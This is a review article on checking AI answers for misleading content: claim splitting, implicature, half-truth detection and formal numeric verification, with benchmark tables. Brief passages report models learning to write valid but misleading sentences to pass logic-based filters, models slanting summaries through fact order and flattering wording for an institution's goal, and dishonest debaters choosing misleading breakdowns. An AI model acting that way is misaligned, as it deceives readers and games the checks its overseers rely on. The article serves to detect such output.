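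Joining two true claims with "and" can also mislead. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a man called John "had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Logically, the order of the two halves doesn't matter, but readers assume that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though both halves are true.

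Part of the explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to follow certain rules of cooperation. The rules listed in *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) include "Be orderly" and "Be relevant". An orderly speaker tells events in the order they happened, and a relevant one wouldn't mention a fight that had nothing to do with the break-up. The reordered stories in the MontageLie benchmark exploit the same expectations.

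A splitter would turn John's sentence into two true claims and lose the order of events. *VeriFact* (Liu et al.) describes a partial remedy in which a model adds a claim for any relation of time or dependence that the splitter missed. The checker could then reject the added claim, "John decided to break up with Marilyn after they had a fight."

Chan and colleagues don't measure how often any of this happens. Someone who knew the tariff applied to France would rarely write "either France or some other European countries". But they point out that "or" is common in news reports and official announcements, and they expect that a model optimised to get past a logic-based filter could learn to write sentences that are valid but misleading.

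### Checking what readers will infer

Their remedy, "claim expansion", has three steps:

1. A language model lists the inferences that readers would probably draw from a claim, including those that don't follow logically.
2. The system tries to derive each inference from the verified facts.
3. The claim's score falls for every inference the system can't derive.

If the model lists $n$ inferences, the simplest version of the score is

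$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of inferences the system can derive}}{n}$$

For the first tariff claim, the model might list four inferences: some tariffs will go up, the increase will be 10%, France may be affected, and other countries may be affected. Only the last is unsupported, so the score is 3/4. As with FActScore, adding harmless items would raise the score without removing the false impression.

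The score can also penalise an accurate claim. Suppose a source reports that the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates by 0.5%. Readers will infer that it may not, which Chan and colleagues agree is reasonable. But that inference doesn't follow logically, so an answer that repeated the source word for word would lose points.

One way to avoid this would be to compare what readers infer from the answer with what they would infer from the source. The statement about the Federal Reserve would then pass, because both suggest the same uncertainty. "It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%" would fail if, according to the source, they definitely will, because only the answer suggests doubt.

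Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may list inferences that are irrelevant or reflect social prejudice, and they suggest giving less weight to inferences the model is unsure about. Their paper makes an argument but reports no experiment, and there seems to be no published test of claim expansion.

### Tests on half-truths

The closest evidence comes from research on half-truths, accurate statements that mislead because they leave something out. In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) built TRACER, a system that infers a claim's unstated message and checks whether omitted evidence undermines it.

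One claim used to test TRACER was "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." An existing fact-checking method, HiSS, rated it true because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's economic policies. It then found evidence that electricity prices had risen faster under Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

TRACER first separates the evidence a claim mentions from the evidence it omits. It then writes down the implied message and the assumptions that message depends on. For each assumption, a model assesses whether the message would be less plausible if the assumption were false. TRACER keeps only the assumptions that matter, looks for omitted evidence about them, and reconsiders the verdict.

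Tang and colleagues added these parts to HiSS one at a time and tested each version on 2,000 political claims from PolitiFact. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the half-truths and most of the claims it flags are half-truths.

| Version | F1 for half-truths | Average F1 for true, half-true and false |
|---|---|---|
| HiSS alone | 44.4 | 59.4 |
| With the implied message | 50.9 | 64.7 |
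| With the message and all its assumptions | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| With only the assumptions that matter | 60.5 | 65.7 |

Writing down the implied message helped by itself, which is encouraging for claim expansion. But when TRACER treated every assumption as important (third row), it detected slightly more half-truths but also produced more false alarms, and the average score fell. A system that lists everything a reader might infer could easily have the same problem with false alarms.

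The full version found 66.8% of the half-truths, up from 37.9% for HiSS alone, but only 55.3% of its half-true verdicts were right. The test set contained just 93 claims that PolitiFact had rated fully true. Ordinary answers probably contain a much larger share of fully true statements, so false alarms could be a bigger problem there.

TRACER also had an advantage that most checkers lack, because its evidence came from the fact-checkers' own articles and already included the missing context. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by having its system search a collection of about 42,000 documents. One model (the Politician) argues for the claim, a second (the Scientist) looks for missing context, and a third judges the debate. The system's F1 score for half-truths was 56.5, compared with 34.1 and 39.7 for two existing methods and 41.5 for a single-model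 version. When given the fact-checkers' evidence, the system scored 61.1, about the same as TRACER.

The debate system scored only 23.8 on a second dataset's category for cherry-picked or conflicting evidence. It still beat the two existing methods, but the result suggests that success on PolitiFact's claims may not carry over to other kinds of text. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

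Models may have more trouble identifying an omitted fact than predicting what readers will conclude. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models could often infer the likely interpretation of a misleading message from the claim and some context, but were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, especially when it did so by omitting information.

A text can also include every important fact and still be slanted. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave models three facts in favour of a decision and three against it, such as the benefits and risks of a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as persuading people to sign up. Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the goal hardly affected which facts the models included, but it made them put favourable facts earlier and describe the facts in more flattering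 terms, for instance by turning a maximum cost of $8,900 into "just $8,900". A detector that checks only for omissions would miss most of this slant.

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks related to deception by language models. All 50 tested for made-up content and nine tested for omissions, but only three touched on statements that are true but misleading.

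### What a formal check can guarantee

*SoK*, the survey of formal methods for fact-checking, argues for logic despite these problems. A typical automated checker returns a label, and its confident mistakes look like its correct answers. A formal derivation can be replayed by a second program and shows which facts led to the verdict. If five reports of an accident give conflicting casualty figures, a solver can identify the two that can't both be right.

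Checking an answer by deriving it from true premises works best with numbers. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a system that checks figures against company filings. To check an answer about Apple's operating expenses in the 2025 financial year, the system takes two figures from the filing, $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration. It gets the formula from a source other than the answer, adds the figures to get $62,151 million, and accepts the answer only if it is within half a million dollars of that total. If the system can't establish the figures or the formula, it gives no verdict.

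In one test with 600 questions, VeriFin accepted none of the 92 wrong answers it judged, while four other methods accepted between six and all 92. (*SoK* mistakenly gives the number of questions, 600, as the number of wrong answers.) VeriFin also rejected 46 of the 501 correct answers it judged. Some of these rejections came from using the wrong inputs, such as checking a correct 2025 figure against 2026 data.

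The benefit of using VeriFin depends on how good the original answers are. For Qwen3-30B's answers to the same questions, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while a language model judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 questions wrong. Of the three methods compared with VeriFin, two accepted none of GPT-5.5's wrong answers and the other accepted one.

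A correct figure can still mislead. Apple's filing shows that its operating expenses rose by about $4.7 billion in 2025. An answer that reported only this could suggest that the company's finances had worsened, although its operating income rose by about $9.8 billion. *FinVerify* (2026), which describes a related system, warns of "false assurance" and notes that an accepted claim is not an audit opinion.

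*SoK* accepts the objection from Chan and colleagues as a real limit on formal methods, but considers it less serious for arithmetic than for rhetoric. A supporter of formal methods could go further and argue that the fault lies in the translation into logic. "If" in ordinary English rarely means what it means in standard logic, so a system that translated it more faithfully might not accept the sentence about interest rates. It could likewise translate John's "and" as "and then". But choosing the right translation requires knowing how readers understand the sentence, which is what Chan and colleagues want to get from a language model.

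The same limit applies to splitting. *SoK* found no criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. That finding covers 121 works up to August 2026, so it doesn't prove that no criterion exists. The survey suggests stating a criterion in natural logic, which reasons directly over the words of a sentence, and testing existing splitters against it.

A splitter that met such a criterion could still lose part of the message, because preserving truth doesn't guarantee preserving implicature. In logic, the sentence about John is true exactly when its two halves are true, so splitting it preserves truth. But the two claims no longer suggest which event came first.

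### How far is the author responsible?

Some definitions of misleading text depend on what the author intended, and others on what readers come to believe. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a statement that intentionally omits important details. Shi and colleagues count any output as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs, whatever the cause. The second definition is more practical for a checker, which can't observe intentions. A checker that uses it can judge an answer deceptive but can't conclude that the author was dishonest.

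The word "systematically" is an important limit because an author can't prevent every unusual reading. A checker should count only the inferences that most readers would draw. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes what a text implies from what a reader might only guess. In one example, Ashley feels guilty about accepting a date with Jake because her friend Lisa used to date him. The text implies that Ashley knows Lisa might be upset. A reader might also guess that the friendship will end, but nothing in the text supports that, so the author isn't responsible for it.

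Models may need explicit instructions to observe this limit. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tests a similar procedure, in which a model lists a question's assumptions and checks each one. Its instructions state that every question contains at least one assumption, so the model always has something to check. As the title indicates, doing these checks badly makes ordinary answers worse. One prompt in *DRInQ* (2026) tells the model not to infer anything from a detail unless the detail is clearly relevant.

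A speaker can also cancel an implicature. In an example from *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), a speaker says that "some places" charge a lot of tax, which suggests that other places don't. The speaker then rules this out by adding, "i think they all do that now". A checker given only the first remark would count that inference against the speaker.

A caveat only helps readers who see it. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines news previews that are factually correct but mislead by omission. If most people read only the preview, a caveat near the end of the article won't protect them, so it is reasonable to judge the preview on its own.

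An omission makes a text misleading if the missing fact would change the conclusion that readers draw. *Debating the Unspoken* gives the example of a politician who claims to have cut the national debt by 15% but doesn't mention that it had risen by 20% earlier in the same term. A debt of 100 would have risen to 120 and then fallen to 102, leaving it higher than at the start of the term. Omission alone isn't enough to make a text misleading, because every text leaves things out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight types of omission in news stories, and one of them, simplifying a complex issue, was more common in real news than in fake news.

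In cases like this, a checker can suggest the missing sentence instead of only lowering the score. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that writes the missing fact before it judges an article. *Beware of deception* describes one that edits a half-truth into an accurate statement, and gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's census. The claim would be much less alarming if it added that the government would provide them.

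## When should a checker see the whole answer instead of its parts?

A checker has to read the whole answer to notice what it implies. In published tests on stated facts, capable checkers usually judged short claims better without splitting them. Splitting was more useful when the text was long, the checker was weak or someone had to search for the evidence.

### When splitting helped and when it hurt

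In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2025) tested three splitters (VeriScore, FActScore and Wice) with three checkers. Each checker also judged the unsplit text, using evidence from a search for the text as a whole. AlignScore was the weakest checker, and GPT-4o-mini was generally stronger than MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking.

The table shows results for single sentences from Wikipedia and for two sets of AI answers, FELM and BingChat. FELM answers average 67 tokens (words or parts of words), and BingChat answers average 352. The BingChat answers are the same Copilot answers that Metropolitansky and Larson used. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported texts accepted and the share of unsupported texts rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

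| Text | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore | Wice | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |
| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.2% | 56.9% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 54.2% | 55.9% | 49.6% |

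On the Wikipedia sentences, all three splitters made MiniCheck worse, but two of them slightly helped AlignScore. An earlier test in *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost.

Hu, Long and Wang conclude that splitting tends to help weaker checkers and longer texts. Their evidence on long answers is less convincing than it looks from the F1 scores. On FELM, FActScore's splitter raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48.1 to 67.5, but balanced accuracy fell slightly. With splitting, MiniCheck accepted 81% of the supported answers, up from 38%, but it also accepted many more unsupported ones. On BingChat, accepting every answer would give an F1 of about 69, higher than any method in the study achieved there.

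### Easier claims, but more chances for error

Hu, Long and Wang explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, where $k_o$ is the complexity of the original and $k_d$ that of its parts. Let $e_r$ be the chance that a bad search result spoils the unsplit verdict. For the split version, $E_d$ is the error from splitting and $E_r$ the error that builds up over many searches. Then

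$$\text{unsplit} = A(k_o)(1-e_r), \qquad \text{split} = A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r)$$

Suppose $e_r$ is 5%, $E_d$ is 10% and $E_r$ is 20%. If splitting raises a weak checker's accuracy from 60% to 90%, overall accuracy rises from 57% to 65%. If splitting raises a strong checker's accuracy only from 85% to 92%, overall accuracy falls from 81% to 66%.

The researchers didn't measure $E_d$ or $E_r$, so the formula explains the pattern but can't predict when to split. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment that varied the length of the text and the number of claims separately. They combined sentences from BingChat into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, and instructed GPT-4o to split each into an exact number of claims. These are some of the F1 scores:

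| Sentences in the text | Unsplit | Best split | Nine claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.94 | 0.93 (two claims) | 0.85 |
| Five | 0.75 | 0.86 (three or four claims) | 0.79 |
| Nine | 0.62 | 0.73 (six claims) | 0.62 |

Moderate splitting helped with the longer texts, but the best number of claims was generally no higher than the number of sentences. FActScore splits much more finely, extracting an average of 58 claims from a BingChat answer.

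Another of their experiments is harder to interpret because some of its labels may be wrong. The researchers added the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia claim but kept the original labels, even though an added sentence could itself be unsupported. With the added sentences, MiniCheck's accuracy on unsplit claims fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting the claims raised it by at most one point.

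### Four kinds of splitting error

Hu, Long and Wang studied the errors that splitting causes by examining texts that a checker had judged correctly when it saw them whole but wrongly when they were split. They describe four kinds.

| Error | Original text | What the splitter did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. | It kept the cancellations and dropped the reason. |
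| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882. | It wrote a claim about "the bacterium" without naming the disease. |
| Over-splitting | North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean. | It wrote a separate claim for each continent. |
| Changed meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank. | It wrote that they did not. |

The first two examples cover lost qualifiers, confused referents and unchecked links. In the other two, splitting the sentence can reverse the verdict. The true sentence about the Arctic Ocean becomes three claims that are false if read literally, because no single continent surrounds it. In the World Bank example, a false sentence passes because it is turned into a true claim.

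GPT-4o then checked a larger sample for these errors, and its results matched a human review of 100 splits 83% of the time. FActScore's splitter mostly over-split, while VeriScore's tended to omit context.

Asking GPT-4o to find the errors and revise the split improved balanced accuracy in all six combinations tested. The largest gain was for FActScore's splits of FELM, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for unsplit text. VeriScore's splits gained about a point or less. Some of the improvement could have come from letting GPT-4o decide that a text needed no splitting, or from GPT-4o being a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, which made the first split.

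### Why one rejected part can sink a true claim

The checkers in that study are now old, but newer models show the same pattern on short claims. Liu and colleagues tested TriQua, their system that separates a claim's qualifiers from its core, on ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 short claims supplied with evidence. The same model split and checked the claims. F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

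| Model | F1, unsplit | F1, TriQua | Supported claims accepted, unsplit | Supported claims accepted, TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.22 | 85.91 | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.59 | 83.46 | 80.8% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.22 | 82.70 | 77.5% | 71.7% |
| GLM-5 | 83.74 | 81.85 | 72.9% | 70.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.23 | 82.33 | 80.4% | 72.7% |

Checking the claim without splitting it did best with all five models, although its lead with the largest Qwen model was too small to matter. VeriScore and RefChecker did worse than TriQua in every case.

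The main reason is that TriQua rejects a claim if the checker rejects any part of it. If a checker correctly accepts each supported part 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept 89% of supported claims with four parts and 74% of those with ten. Under an average such as FActScore, a single mistake would lower the score by only one part's share. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) applies the same strict rule to whole answers, so one false alarm among dozens of claims flags a correct answer.

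TriQua's strictness caught too few additional errors to be worth it. With Qwen3.5-122B, TriQua rejected 96.5% of unsupported claims, compared with 96.4% without splitting.

However, some of TriQua's rejections were correct. Liu and colleagues examined 50 claims that TriQua had rejected although the dataset's label and the unsplit check both counted them as supported. Of these claims, 23 had a flaw, such as an exaggeration or the wrong scope, that the unsplit check had missed. TriQua was too strict on 20, and the other seven disagreements had various causes. Some of the unsplit method's lead therefore comes from faulty labels. The review covered only disagreements in which the label agreed with the unsplit method, so it can't show which method would do better with more accurate labels.

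ClearFacts also favours unsplit checking because its claims are short, averaging about 20 to 36 tokens, so a capable model can consider every part at once. The test with nine-sentence texts suggests that a model is more likely to overlook something in a long answer.

One of the main reasons to split an answer is to improve search, and this reason doesn't apply when the evidence is supplied. A search for one specific claim may find a page that a search for a whole paragraph would miss. *QuanTemp* (2024), which tested numerical claims, reports that turning each claim into several questions improved the verdicts, especially on claims with conflicting evidence, and attributes this to better search results. But each extra search may also find misleading evidence. Because the ClearFacts results used supplied evidence, they don't show which approach is better for open search.

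### Training a splitter to suit its checker

Instead of choosing between the whole text and the smallest possible parts, a splitter can learn what size suits a particular checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* measures the size of a claim by its atomicity:

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of pieces of information})$$

A checker's confidence in a claim is the gap between the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False". With retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was most confident about claims with one piece of information (an atomicity of 0). A smaller model trained on FActScore data was most confident about claims with four pieces (an atomicity of 2).

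The paper's method, dynamic decomposition, trains a small model to decide whether to split each claim in two. The model gets a reward when the checker is more confident about the new claims than about the old one. The process ends when the model leaves every remaining claim whole.

For text from PerplexityAI, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. For text from ChatGPT, the checker often became more confident without becoming more accurate. On four-piece claims with retrieved evidence, its confidence was 0.644, compared with 0.616 with FActScore's splitter, but its accuracy was 0.652, compared with 0.844. Rewarding confidence is still risky even if the true difference in accuracy is smaller than this. It may be smaller because most four-piece claims from ChatGPT probably contain an error, so a checker could get high accuracy by rejecting nearly all of them.

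*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* describes a method that also rewards the quality of the claims. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned from about 13,700 splits by a model 50 times its size. It then trained on three rewards: one for the right output format, one for leading the checker to the right verdict and one for passing a checklist. Let $\bar{p}$ combine the checker's probabilities that the claims are supported (as a geometric mean), and let $\ell$ be 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't. The reward for the verdict is

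$$r = 1 - (\bar{p} - \ell)^2$$

Another model applies the checklist. A claim scores zero unless it is a complete sentence that makes one verifiable statement. The remaining checks have different weights:

| Check | Weight |
|---|---|
| Could someone without the context use the claim to find the right evidence? | 0.40 |
| Does it name people, events and relations explicitly? | 0.30 |
| Does it include the qualifiers it depends on? | 0.15 |
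| Does it avoid adding information? | 0.15 |

Under these weights, a lost qualifier counts as a fairly minor fault. "The drug cured the disease" would still score 0.85 if it had lost the words "in mice" but passed every other check.

Across six test sets, the trained model had an average F1 of 71.75. The same base model scored 69.76 with VeriScore's instructions, dynamic decomposition scored 65.91, and the much larger teacher model scored 71.07. But on the two sets of whole answers, the trained model scored slightly lower than its untrained version with the same prompt (67.2 against 68.6 on FELM, and 59.2 against 60.0 on BingChat). The main comparison also has no unsplit baseline, so it doesn't show whether this splitter is better than not splitting.

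The checklist seems to prevent the model from adapting too narrowly to one checker. When the researchers rewarded only the format and the verdict, and skipped the teacher's examples, the model wrote fewer claims per PerplexityAI sentence (1.49 instead of 2.36), and its F1 on FELM fell to 64.9, below the untrained model's score. Even the full method depends on its checker. With a different checker, its F1 on BingChat was only 18.7, which the researchers attribute partly to that checker's tendency to reject long answers.

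### Should the author or the checker make the split?

An author knows what an ambiguous sentence in their answer means, but if the context doesn't settle the meaning, anyone else splitting the answer has to guess or, like Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify, leave the sentence out. However, an author who splits their own answer can leave out a weak link. In OpenAI's debate experiments, dishonest debaters deliberately chose misleading breakdowns. Honest people also leave out links, as Ansari and Liza's annotators did when they cited too few premises for their own reasoning.

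An independent splitter has no incentive to hide a weak claim, and it rarely misreads one in straightforward text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual review of 410 claims that a model extracted from biographies and answers about science and geography. One claim misstated the answer, 13 needed more context and three were missing. The review did not test separately for missing links between claims, where an independent splitter might make more mistakes.

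Other methods can do much worse. A splitter based on grammatical structure produced the claim "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" (*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, 2024). According to the same paper, FActScore's claims often repeat earlier information and add a little more, which makes it harder to tell which part is wrong.

Whether the splitter sees the evidence also matters. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* describes a splitter that sees only the answer, so that the evidence can't influence how it words the claims. In *CLAIR-Fin*, the splitter first reads short excerpts from the financial documents so that its claims use the same terms. This makes evidence easier to match, but it could also shift the claims' meaning from what the answer stated towards what the documents support.

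No published experiment seems to compare how an answer's author and its checker split it into claims. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) comes closest, comparing how human annotators and ChatGPT split 277 sentences. They produced the same number of claims for 211 sentences, with very similar wording. ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 and fewer for 18. But neither the annotators nor ChatGPT did the splitting as the author, so the result shows only that two outside readers often agree.

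A fair comparison would also need a standard for splitting answers well, and *SoK* found none. It notes that making a claim understandable on its own doesn't settle details such as which population or period it covers.

One compromise is to have the author list the claims and links, have an independent splitter make its own list from the answer, and then examine anything that appears on only one list. This would expose some omitted links and misreadings, but it would miss any link that both lists left out.

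### Checking the parts, the links and the whole

None of these approaches catches every kind of error, so a careful checker could combine them in three steps:

1. **Check the parts.** Compare each claim, with its qualifiers, with evidence found for that claim. Allow "unverified" as a verdict.
2. **Check the declared links.** Test whether each conclusion follows from the premises the author cites, and write down any missing premise so that someone can look for evidence.
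3. **Read the whole.** List what most readers would infer from the wording, the order and the choice of facts, then test those inferences against the source.

Each of these answers would fail at a different step:

| Answer | Parts | Links | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player was Pitcher of the Year (he was Pitcher of the Week). | Fail | None | Not needed |
| A drug lowers blood pressure, so it prevents strokes. | The fact about blood pressure passes | Fail without more evidence | Not needed |
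| The city cut its police budget in March. Burglaries rose in April. | Pass | None declared | Fail if the source shows no connection |

The checker should report the three results separately instead of averaging them.

Researchers have tested the first step much more than the other two. The evidence for the second comes mainly from maths problems and logic puzzles. For the third, reading the whole text worked better than checking separate claims on MontageLie, but nobody seems to have tested listing what readers would infer.

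There also seems to be no published test of all three steps together. The closest is by Akhter and colleagues, who asked a model, Qwen3-14B, to decide whether a rumour was true. They gave it the whole rumour, its parts, the evidence and, in most versions, a verdict on each part.

| What the model received with the rumour | F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, with no parts | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct verdicts and matched evidence | 0.627 |
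| Parts with correct verdicts and all the evidence repeated | 0.587 |
| Parts with matched evidence but no verdicts | 0.549 |
| Parts with Qwen's own verdicts and matched evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with Qwen's own verdicts and all the evidence repeated | 0.434 |

Correct verdicts and matched evidence helped, but people had supplied both. The last row is closest to an automated system that lacks a good way to match evidence to each part, and its result is much worse than reading the rumour unsplit. Qwen's own verdicts with matched evidence did slightly better than the unsplit rumour, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

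Errors in the first step can therefore mislead a checker that reads the whole afterwards. Allowing "unverified" as a verdict on a part may reduce this problem. A second model labelled 35% of the parts "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen. It was less accurate on the parts, but with matched evidence its verdicts led to a similar average F1 for the whole rumour (0.584). Its results varied widely between runs, however. Another safeguard would be for the checker to write down what the whole answer suggests before it sees any verdicts on the parts, but Akhter and colleagues did not test that order.
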